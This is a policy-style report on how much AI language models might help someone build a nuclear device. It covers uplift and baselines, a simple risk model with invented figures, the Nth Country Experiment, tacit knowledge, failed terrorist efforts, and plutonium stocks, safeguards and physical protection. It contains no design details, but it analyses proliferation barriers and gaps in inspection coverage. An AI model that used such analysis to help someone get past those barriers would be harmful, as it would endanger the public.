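# AI assistance with nuclear weapons: how large the risk is, how it is tested and how it is limited

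## The barriers to a nuclear device and the meaning of AI uplift

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large collections of text and can explain physics, summarise technical literature and write computer code. Much of that text is scientific, so governments and AI companies have had to ask whether these models could help someone without specialist training obtain plutonium and build a nuclear device. This question has had less attention than similar questions about biological and chemical weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) suggest that AI developers may have held back from working on it because progress seemed to require deep nuclear expertise and access to secrets.

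Experts generally hold that the main barrier to a nuclear device is obtaining fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at its core. A chatbot cannot supply this material. AI most directly affects knowledge, which is usually considered a lower barrier. How much AI adds to the risk therefore depends on how far a lack of knowledge was holding people back, and on whether AI changes anything besides knowledge.

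### The material

In its 2022 glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines fissile isotopes as those that can be split by neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. In policy discussions, fissile material means material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, chiefly plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in reactor fuel, where it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A few states extract it in large industrial plants, and the product is called separated plutonium. The IAEA glossary puts separated plutonium and plutonium in used fuel in different categories because used fuel would take more time and effort to turn to weapons use. Separated plutonium therefore falls under the strictest controls.

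"Weapons-grade" describes only some of the plutonium that concerns inspectors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2021), in *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, sorts plutonium by its mix of isotopes into super-grade, weapons-grade, fuel-grade and reactor-grade. The IAEA applies the same accounting rule to all four grades. "Weapons-usable" is the better term for this wider class.

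Policy papers often cite two quantities of nuclear material. One is the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium. This is the approximate amount for which inspectors cannot exclude the possibility of a device, and they use it as an accounting unit when setting their goals. The other is the threshold for Category I, the class of material that international rules on physical protection treat most strictly. Category I includes 2 kg or more of unirradiated plutonium, and the classification determines how the material must be guarded. Neither quantity is an engineering figure, though public documents sometimes present the 8 kg as the amount a bomb requires.

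### Uplift, baseline and non-expert

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI system, compared with what the same person could do without it. Organizations use the word differently, so two companies that both report "low uplift" may have measured different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that randomly give some participants access to AI and withhold it from others, collects these usages. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties the word to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out in the real world. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar focus on weapons but does not define a method. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it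 means the improvement from one model version to the next, without comparing human performance.

Case Lackner and Kara describe uplift as giving a malicious actor new capabilities. That is stricter than the definition above, since help that only makes an existing task faster or more likely to succeed would not count. Their own findings, though, are mostly about speeding up things an adversary could already attempt.

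Every claim of uplift also needs a baseline, the tools that a person is assumed to have without the AI system. Researchers usually allow the comparison group basic internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, points out that this baseline is getting harder to keep free of AI, because search engines now include AI and AI has written some of the pages they find. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person completes some technical exercise 20% of the time with a library and a search engine, 50% of the time with last year's AI model and 55% of the time with this year's. The new model's uplift is 35 percentage points against the library and search engine, and 5 against last year's model. The larger figure measures the effect of AI as a whole on the risk, and the smaller one measures what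 a company adds by releasing one more model. Some of the experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted said it is unclear how much of the help is new, because computers could already sift large amounts of data before the latest generation of AI.

A non-expert is a person without professional training in nuclear science or engineering. A chemistry graduate, a skilled machinist and a school-leaver all qualify, and AI would presumably help them by different amounts. A result for "non-experts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the testers used. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state whether participants are novices or practitioners and how much experience they have with AI tools, and to treat a single study as informative only about the configuration it tested.

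### Three barriers

An improvised nuclear device is a crude weapon built outside a state arsenal. The most significant barrier to building one is getting enough fissile material, not expertise, according to *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter of the US National Academies' assessment of nuclear terrorism for the federal government. Case Lackner and Kara also call access to material the main bottleneck for a non-state actor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reaches the same view in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). It adds that, unlike in biology and chemistry, it is hard to point to specialist nuclear knowledge that is dangerous by itself, apart from knowledge about the security of materials and facilities.

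This agreement is a little weaker as evidence than it might seem, because the Forum funded and co-hosted the workshops from which Case Lackner and Kara wrote their paper, so the two documents draw on the same conversations. The Forum's members also have an interest in a conclusion that puts most of the burden on nuclear facilities, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong. The National Academies worked separately, and their reason is easy to check. *The Risks Associated with Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* (2024), another chapter of the assessment, observes that manufacturing these materials takes major industrial facilities, which non-state actors can't build and run. They would therefore need material that a state has already made, and states keep most of it under heavy guard.

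The second barrier is knowledge of what a device requires and why. The National Academies see no shortage of open information on improvised devices, but warn that its accuracy can be suspect. An AI system that repeats public information therefore adds little, but one that could reliably identify which information is accurate would help someone who cannot judge this more than additional information would. Some historical cases bear directly on how much a lack of knowledge has limited past efforts.

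The third barrier is carrying out the project, which requires people with practised skills to work together for a long time without attracting the attention of the authorities. *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (National Academies, 2024) lists operational security and trained specialists from several disciplines among the capabilities that a group would need. Much of what such specialists can do depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and from colleagues and which documents do not fully convey. It is uncertain how well an AI system trained mainly on documents grasps this knowledge. Each additional specialist also makes secrecy harder, because that person may talk, be noticed or change their mind.

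Scott Roecker, who heads work on nuclear materials security at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025) that AI could help an adversary gain important knowledge for an improvised device more quickly. He makes the point in a single sentence and gives no evidence for it. The claim is about speed, which is not quite the same as the chance of success, since someone who would have learned the material anyway only gains time. But time has some value to a project that must stay hidden, so the claim is relevant to the third barrier as well as the second.

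### The lone person, the group and the state

A lot of confusion in this debate comes from quoting evidence about one kind of actor as if it applied to another.

The National Academies' finding that expertise is not the main barrier was about terrorists. Their related remark, that the expertise for a crude device may be within reach, was about a group that already holds highly enriched uranium. Neither shows that one untrained person could build a device, even with the material, and because the remark concerns uranium, it is weaker support for claims about plutonium. For a lone non-expert, knowledge may be a very high barrier. AI could then produce a large relative improvement in that person's knowledge, while the lack of material, colleagues and workshop skill keeps the overall chance of success close to zero.

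Unlike an individual, a state can build industrial plants, employ thousands of people and protect a programme by law. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) raises the possibility that language models may soon replace some of the skilled personnel whom a programme has traditionally needed to design a bomb and conceal the work. This is a serious argument about governments, backed by a formal model, but it offers almost no guidance on individuals working alone, because they have no programme in which a model could replace skilled staff.

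The National Academies describe a continuum between state and non-state actors, which includes armed groups that act as proxies for governments and sometimes escape their control. Roecker also sees the distinction as blurred. According to the National Academies, state assistance of any kind would substantially increase a group's chance of success. A government-backed group is therefore closer to a state when estimating risk. AI companies mostly test for help to individuals or small groups, and their results provide little evidence about groups with state backing.

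### A simple model

Multiplication makes the argument about bottlenecks more precise. Let *N* be the number of attempts in some period, and let *m*, *k* and *o* be the chances that an attempt gets past the barriers of material, knowledge and organisation. Then

expected successes = *N* × *m* × *k* × *o*.

Suppose that *m* = 0.001, *k* = 0.1 and *o* = 0.1. These are invented numbers rather than estimates. Each attempt then has a 0.00001 chance of success, or one in 100,000, and the expected number of successes in ten attempts is 0.0001.

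| Case (all numbers invented) | *N* | *m* | *k* | *o* | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Better knowledge | 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| Perfect knowledge | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Material easier to obtain | 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| More attempts | 500 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

An AI system that raised *k* from 0.1 to 0.5 would multiply the risk by five, to one in 2,000 for the whole period, which is still small. Perfect knowledge would raise *k* to one and multiply the risk by ten. In general, better knowledge can multiply the risk by at most 1/*k*, because a probability cannot exceed one. If knowledge was not scarce before chatbots, and *k* was already 0.8, better knowledge could multiply the risk by at most 1.25.

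The other terms have more room to rise. With *m* at 0.001, the chance of obtaining material could in principle increase a thousandfold, and *N* has no mathematical limit. Such increases are not necessarily likely, since physical protection exists to keep *m* where it is, but the room for them suggests that a small error of judgement about either term could have serious consequences. *N*, the number of attempts, depends on motive, which the National Academies treat as a separate requirement alongside access and capability. They think the number and variety of groups with such a motive is probably growing, and Roecker reports a resurgence of interest among ideological groups. AI might also increase *N* if it made a hopeless project look feasible to people who would otherwise never have started.

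Under the formula, changes in knowledge matter even though material is the main barrier, because doubling *k* has exactly the same effect on the total as doubling *m*, however small *m* is. A low *m* keeps the absolute risk low, so five times the risk is still a small number. Whether it is small enough to accept depends on the harm. The National Academies put the possible deaths from a detonation in a major city at tens or hundreds of thousands, so a fivefold increase in a one-in-10,000 chance of that is not obviously negligible.

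If AI raises knowledge from *k*₀ to *k*₁ and changes nothing else, the formula gives *N* × *m* × *o* × (*k*₁ − *k*₀) additional expected successes. Testing an AI model with volunteers might give some idea of *k*₁ − *k*₀, but not of the other three terms, which depend on guards, police work and the number of people who want to try. When AI developers set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger protections are required, they are mostly choosing a value for *k*₁ and relying on other people's judgement for the rest.

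### Where the model fails

The barriers are not independent of each other, though Mueller (2008), a sceptic about nuclear terrorism, describes them that way. His list includes the need for material, specialist scientists and total secrecy over a long period. The group most able to obtain material is probably also the one with the best people and the tightest discipline. Multiplying the average chances of overcoming each barrier would therefore probably understate that group's chance of overcoming them all.

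Another invented example shows how correlation between the three factors raises the starting risk and weakens the proportional effect of knowledge on it. Suppose that one in every hundred attempts comes from a capable group with *m* = 0.05 and with *k* and *o* both at 0.6, while the other ninety-nine have *m* = 0.0005 and *k* and *o* both at 0.095. The averages still round to 0.001, 0.1 and 0.1, but the average chance of success per attempt is now about 0.00018, some eighteen times higher than the simple product. Nearly all of that chance comes from the one capable group. Perfect knowledge for everybody would multiply the average chance by a little under two, compared with ten in the simple model.

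The barriers are also linked in other ways, which can increase or reduce the effect of AI on the risk. Recruiting specialists gives a project more knowledge but makes it harder to keep secret. If AI let a group manage with fewer recruits, it would raise both *k* and *o*. With *k* going from 0.1 to 0.5 and *o* from 0.1 to 0.2, the risk in the first example would rise tenfold instead of fivefold. But asking a commercial chatbot questions leaves a record with a company that may monitor accounts. If that halved *o*, the same gain in knowledge would multiply the risk by two and a half. AI might also affect *m* by making it easier to gather information about how facilities protect their material. The workshops of the Vienna Center and the Frontier Model Forum mainly discussed this possibility, which the simple argument about bottlenecks leaves out.

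Treating each barrier as pass or fail is also a simplification. The National Academies expect an improvised device to be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield, so "success" covers a wide range of outcomes. Better knowledge might change how well a device works without much changing the chance that an attempt produces one.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has measured any of the four terms. The National Academies call the probability of nuclear terrorism low but put no figure on it. They know of no case in which terrorists have acquired a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device. That record suggests the product of the four terms has been low so far, but it cannot show how much of this is due to the guards around the material and how much to the ignorance, disorganisation or small number of the people who wanted it.

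## What history shows about knowledge as a barrier

A few historical cases help separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of missing material. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a bomb without access to secrets. Several governments did obtain secrets, in some cases detailed designs, and still needed years to make a weapon.

### The Nth Country Experiment

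After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon, in 1960, American officials worried about which country would be next, a concern they called the Nth country problem. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without using classified information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Most of the public evidence about the project comes from interviews that Dobson and Selden gave decades later and from heavily censored official reports published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University.

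The operating rules asked for a "militarily significant" explosive yield without giving a figure. A few of these weapons were supposed to give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and technical staff for unclassified work. Under US law, anything they wrote about weapon design was classified from the moment they wrote it. They could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, because the organisers feared that a weapons designer's raised eyebrows might give them a hint.

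The laboratory planned for the project to last one year, but it took three years and about three person-years of work. The physicists had a first complete design for a plutonium weapon by the end of 1965 and a final draft report a year later. In April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", and Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere. They learned whether the weapon would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, the weapons designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

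Such a design may take less than three years. The physicists passed over an option they could have finished much sooner, partly because the harder problem interested them more. Two reviewers of the project, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, called this a logical choice for a scientist but said a real government might care more about quick results.

The result is strong evidence that good physicists did not need secret documents to design a weapon on paper, even in the 1960s. Their advantages over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, included twenty years of published science and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told Congress in 1945 that this knowledge was the big secret. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, points out that every would-be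 nuclear state since August 1945 has had it too.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about what non-experts could do. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Livermore never repeated the exercise with engineers, undergraduates or members of the public, so nobody knows how much worse less qualified people would have done.

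It is also hard to tell whether leaked classified information affected the experiment's result. The physicists recorded possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors have removed the details, along with the official conclusions about how practical the design was. Public judgments of the experiment therefore rest on a few declassified sentences and the memories of people who had reason to be proud of the work.

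Nobody built the device. By later accounts the report contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make it, but none tried. The physicists also assumed that their imaginary country had plutonium, so the experiment left out the main barrier and tested only part of what remained. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff, and named plutonium production as the major expense.

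### Governments that had the documents

Some governments that received a finished nuclear weapon design did not save much time, which suggests that designing a weapon is not most of the difficulty of building one.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, describes how the Soviet Union and Britain tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it were among the best physicists in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also took longer than the Manhattan Project, and it ended up with a significantly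 different design.

Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds an American example. When the United States opened its second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests still failed, and one left the test tower standing.

Pakistan may be the most striking case. According to press reports, China gave it blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this barely sped up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a weapon. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because he relies on news reports and cannot know how long Pakistan would have taken without the blueprints and uranium.

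Iraq was good at buying equipment but needed time to learn to operate it. When it was defeated in 1991, it had not solved all the problems of producing fissile material or designing a weapon. In Dennis's view, foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the programme because they didn't understand how skilled the Iraqis were. Libya reportedly paid the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan for a complete production system. The system never arrived in full, and Dennis doubts that anybody in Libya could have used it.

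### Groups that tried

The non-state cases say less about knowledge, because the attempts ended so early.

Al-Qaeda was seriously interested in nuclear weapons. Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005) reports that Osama bin Laden allegedly tried to buy uranium for $1.5 million in the early 1990s and seems to have fallen for a fraud. In August 2001 he met two Pakistani nuclear scientists, and later that year searchers found crude sketches of nuclear weapons in the group's Afghan camps. By then the American invasion had driven al-Qaeda from its base, so nobody knows what it would have done with more time.

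Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also wanted nuclear weapons. It had plenty of money and some members with scientific training, and it made chemical weapons, but it never obtained fissile material.

These failures fit the view that material is the main barrier, but they hardly test it, because a group that never obtains the material can't find out whether it has the skill to use it. Only the apparent fraud bears on knowledge, since a buyer with expertise would presumably have been harder to cheat. Bin Laden also met with scientists, which suggests that al-Qaeda thought documents were not enough.

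### The tacit-knowledge argument

The best-known explanation for the slow state programmes comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Both worked at the University of Edinburgh, and they interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. They wanted to know whether the world could ever lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

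1. Science and engineering depend partly on tacit knowledge.
2. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes a lot of this knowledge.
3. People who have only the documents must therefore recreate the missing skills themselves, which is slow.
4. Tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it, so it disappears if they retire or die without training successors.
5. If governments stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the weapons would therefore be "uninvented", in an important though qualified sense, and making them again would be partly a matter of reinventing them.

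The conclusion is about disarmament, and scholars still use it in that field. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with taking apart the network of materials and institutions that supports the weapons. The second and third steps matter most for AI because they concern what someone with excellent documents and no experience can do.

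Few people would dispute that tacit knowledge exists. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, yet other laboratories often could not build a cyclotron without hiring one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, hired one of these students to be sure of success.

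There is also good evidence that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he expected the design work to be no great challenge. The laboratory's staff eventually grew into the thousands, and a large share of them dealt with engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Decades later, designers with some of the world's most powerful computers insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgement. Dennis reports that the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty people at that level. All of this describes an advanced arsenal, though, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to make a crude weapon.

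The step from documents to slowness is where I think the historical evidence is thinnest, and the Soviet case shows why.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that Soviet engineers had to build an entire plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge of the bomb. Britain lost its American sources when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and it changed the design partly because of safety concerns. Livermore's designers faced no such obstacles, but they had chosen to try weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos. A lack of tacit knowledge probably delayed all three programs, but no one can say by how much.

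### Objections to the argument

People can learn skills they lack or have lost. The Manhattan Project's designers began with no experience of making nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all eventually built them. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme but causes more early failures, raises costs and lengthens the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi could accept most of this, since they claim only that reinvention would be much harder than people suppose. The disagreement is about the length of the delay, which seems to be a matter of years for a determined government.

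A delay of that kind may be worse for a small group than for a state. A government can pay for years of failed attempts and protect the people making them, but a group in hiding risks being discovered with each failure. A missing skill that only slows a state could therefore end a group's project, though no historical case shows this happening with nuclear weapons.

Another objection is that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, manufacturers built the skill into a machine, and users now need only learn to run it. To the extent that industry has done the same for skills relevant to weapons, evidence from the 1940s exaggerates the barrier today. Iraq's purchases still left it with a lot to learn, though, which suggests some caution about this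 objection.

In the Nth Country Experiment, held at Livermore in the 1960s, three newcomers produced a credible design without any apprenticeship or secret documents. They apparently succeeded where the staff of the newly founded laboratory, who had every document, had failed twice in the 1950s. This is partly because the staff wanted something new, while the newcomers would have been content with the performance of 1945. The staff's designs also had to work when tested in the desert, whereas the newcomers' design had to satisfy expert readers. Frank, who knew the experiment from the inside, did not think it had made practical understanding unimportant. He told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find "the transfer of knowledge and understanding" much more difficult.

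MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their research does not rule out people building a crude device reasonably quickly if they are prepared to take short cuts. South Africa did this to some extent, but through a state programme that American intelligence knew about.

### Could a capable group do it?

In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Wier and Bunn (2006) examined whether terrorists could build a crude nuclear device. Based on the physical facts about fission, nuclear materials and weapon design, they concluded that a nuclear attack is potentially within the capabilities of a well-organised and sophisticated terrorist group, though it might be among the hardest missions such a group could attempt. If a highly capable group had a stolen bomb, or enough material to make one, they saw "few grounds for confidence" that the group would be unable to use it.

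It is easy to read too much into that last phrase. Governments have no reason to relax, but the phrase is not an estimate of how likely success is, and it applies only if a highly capable group has the material. Bunn, like the National Academies, thinks that terrorists could not make the material themselves. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that making it took over 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). The rest would still be a very large undertaking for most groups.

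Other experts mostly held a similar view. Popular Science interviewed more than a dozen specialists in nuclear arms, and almost all thought that assembling a crude bomb was extremely difficult but by no means impossible. Looking back on the Nth Country Experiment after the attacks of September 2001, Selden thought it possible for a terrorist group with strong technical skills and a lot of resources. More recently, Case Lackner and Kara, citing Wier and Bunn, suggest that a non-state actor might build a crude device from public information. Today's agreement that material is the bottleneck therefore rests partly on a judgement from 2006. The physics has not changed since then, but the judgement did not concern an untrained individual.

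The sceptics replied the same year. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay on two other studies, including a book by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, calls the danger of terrorists building a weapon from scratch "greatly exaggerated", but says there is no room for complacency. Mueller is sceptical for related reasons.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Wier and Bunn ask what a strong group could do once it had the material. The review essay is about how likely a group is to get both the material and the expertise. Someone could think that a capable group with the material would have an even chance of success, but that such a group has only a tiny chance of ever getting it, without contradicting either side. The two sides do disagree about how reassuring the difficulty of the final stage is, and this remains unsettled because no group has ever reached that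 stage.

### What follows for AI

An AI model that restates written knowledge adds little if that knowledge was not scarce. The Nth Country Experiment is the best evidence that it was not, because trained people produced a design from the open literature of the 1960s. People in the Soviet, Pakistani and early Livermore programmes had better documents than any library holds and still struggled, which also suggests that restating written knowledge adds little.

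But whether knowledge is scarce depends on the reader. A patient explanation could help someone who cannot follow an article that a physicist can use. We cannot measure this effect from history, because every successful project had trained scientists. The closest evidence comes from biology, where researchers have run a trial with novices.

The cases also support a more worrying reading, in which people lacked practical troubleshooting and a model that supplied it could add a good deal more. The evidence includes the cyclotron builders who needed Lawrence's students and the Iraqis who had equipment they could not yet run. Iran reportedly brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor, which Dennis interprets as an attempt to buy tacit knowledge. Governments would probably not pay for advisers if documents were enough. The claim that AI could replace some of the skilled staff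 in a state programme depends on this reading.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". How far a model could do an adviser's job depends partly on whether the missing knowledge is only unwritten or can't be written at all. Much practical advice has never been written down only because nobody bothered, and an experienced colleague can put it into words when someone describes a problem. A language model might learn to do that too. Other skills, such as a machinist's feel for a material, can't be put into words, so text would not convey them. Historians rarely say which kind a programme was missing, probably because the participants didn't know either.

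Even a very good adviser cannot replace all of the practice. Designers acquire judgement partly by finding out that they were wrong, which requires materials, equipment and results. AI might reduce the number of failures. This could matter a lot for states because, according to Dennis, the main benefit of tacit knowledge being slow to acquire is that other governments have time to notice a programme and respond.

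The al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo cases are more relevant to a lone non-expert, but they don't strongly support either reading, because both groups failed before their technical skill was really tested. The state cases suggest that a model's score on textbook questions is a poor guide to the danger. Such questions test knowledge that trained people could already get from a library, and the answers are weak evidence of whether the model could help someone whose work has gone wrong.

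## How plutonium is controlled and what experts expect AI to change

Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo never had fissile material, which probably did more to stop them from building a nuclear weapon than any gaps in their knowledge of physics. Governments try to keep plutonium from such groups through a chain of custody, in which somebody owns, counts and guards the material from the plant that separates it to its final reactor or burial site. In 2025, AI developers and nuclear security experts met to discuss whether AI could weaken that chain.

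### Who holds the plutonium

The world had about 570 t of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms control experts whose estimates most policy papers use. About 140 t is in weapons or available for making them. The panel classes the other 430 t as not available for weapons, mostly because it came from civilian programmes or because its owners have promised not to use it in weapons. This distinction is mainly legal and political rather than physical.

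Separated plutonium by owner at the beginning of 2025, in tonnes:

| Owner | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 88 | 106.1 |
| United States | 38.4 | 49.4 |
| France | about 6 | 99.3 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 116.8 |
| China | about 3 | 0.04 (declared for 2016) |
| India | less than 1 | about 10 |
| Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | less than 1 each | none listed |
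| Japan | none | 44.4 |
| Other states without nuclear weapons | none | about 3 |
| World | about 140 | about 430 |

The panel's text gives 116.1 t for Russia in the last column, but the parts it lists add up to 106.1 t, which also fits the world total better. Most of the American 49.4 t is still in weapon components, although the government has declared it surplus.

These numbers vary in reliability. The weapons figures for the United States and Britain come from official data, and most of the civilian figures come from declarations that governments send to the IAEA. The rest, including the figure for Russia's large weapons stock, are outside estimates, often with large uncertainties, as the panel explains in its overview, *Fissile material stocks*. The overview gives a slightly lower world total of 565 t because it counts some of the civilian plutonium differently.

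Owners often keep their plutonium in another country. *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that Japan owns 44.4 t but has only 8.6 t at home. Britain stores 21.7 t of the rest and France 14.1 t, because Japan sent used fuel to both countries for processing. According to the industry association JAIF, Japan's government has published a yearly account of this plutonium since 1994 and intends to have the overseas stock made into fuel abroad for use in Japanese reactors. Including foreign-owned material, Britain holds 140.9 t of civilian plutonium and France 113.7 t, which together make up about 45% of all the separated plutonium in the world.

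For a private group, the supply consists of a few very large stocks held by governments or by companies under close government control. Hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium exist in 22 countries, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), and far fewer countries have large amounts of separated plutonium.

### Inspection and protection

Two systems control plutonium. Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors audit a country's records to detect whether its government is taking plutonium from the civilian programme to make weapons. Physical protection, such as guards at stores, is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs. Because the two systems are separate, a country can do well at one and badly at the other.

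The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and most of the agency's agreements are with states of this kind, as CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) notes. The operator of a plant keeps accounts of everything that enters, leaves or stays there, and the government passes them on. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The significant quantity determines how sensitive all this needs to be. For separated plutonium, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg within about a month. A government that expects to be caught that quickly has less reason to try. (Finding a plant that a government has never declared is a separate and harder task, which matters for secret state programmes.)

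States with nuclear weapons have no such general duty, and they own most of the plutonium. By the panel's count, about 50 t of the world's 570 t is under IAEA safeguards. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, can inspect another 99 t in France. The United States may monitor a further 15 t in Russia under a 1997 agreement, though the panel thinks it unlikely that it is doing so at present. The remaining 405 t or so, 70% of the total, is not subject to outside inspection.

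Militaries hold much of the 405 t of plutonium, probably under some of the heaviest security that exists, and a state that already has nuclear weapons has little need to divert civilian material in secret. But outsiders have no way to check that the material is all there. If some went missing, the rest of the world would depend on the owner to notice and report it.

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the main treaty on guarding such material. It originally covered mostly civilian material in international transport. A 2005 amendment, in force since 2016, extended it to material used, stored or transported within a country, and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Members must set up a system of physical protection and make it a crime to steal or smuggle nuclear material.

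The Convention also contains the table of categories. Plutonium falls into Category I at a quarter of the significant quantity, so the strictest protection applies well below the amount whose loss inspectors aim to detect. Category I material must be stored in a protected area that only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter, with guards who are in close contact with a response force. The requirements are lighter for smaller amounts.

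The treaty doesn't apply to material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes, so it covers nothing in the weapons column of the table above. It also has no inspectors. Each government is responsible for protecting material on its own territory, and outside reviews happen when a government asks for them. More countries have been asking, according to The Foreign Service Journal, which also reports that the IAEA is revising its nuclear security guidelines. The last revision was in 2011, long before chatbots were a security concern.

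International cooperation on nuclear terrorism has narrowed. A joint American and Russian initiative had grown to 89 member countries when it paused after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026), 63 of the countries in the index belong to the successor group, but Russia, China and India do not. All three have civilian plants that separate plutonium, and together they own more than a third of the world's stock.

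### The rules from production to disposal

Different rules matter at different points in the chain:

| Stage | Who has custody | Main international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A few state-run or state-supervised plants | IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons; elsewhere only where the state has agreed to inspection |
| Storage | Plant operators and governments | The same inspection rules, plus Category I protection for civilian material |
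| Transport | Licensed carriers, under state supervision | Category I protection; for international shipments, assurances between governments in advance |
| Use as fuel | Fuel factories and reactor operators | Inspection and protection continue; after use, the plutonium counts as part of the used fuel |
| Disposal | Governments | IAEA safeguards, where they apply, end only when nobody could practicably recover the material |

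The world's stock of separated plutonium is growing. France, Russia, Japan, India and China have civilian plants that separate it, though Japan's produced none in 2025. Declared civilian stocks grew by about 5 tonnes during 2024, to 379 tonnes, with France adding 3 tonnes and Russia a little over 1 tonne. China last declared its stock for 2016, so the true increase may be larger. India and Pakistan also produce plutonium for weapons, Israel probably does, and North Korea can. No treaty forbids any of this civilian or military production.

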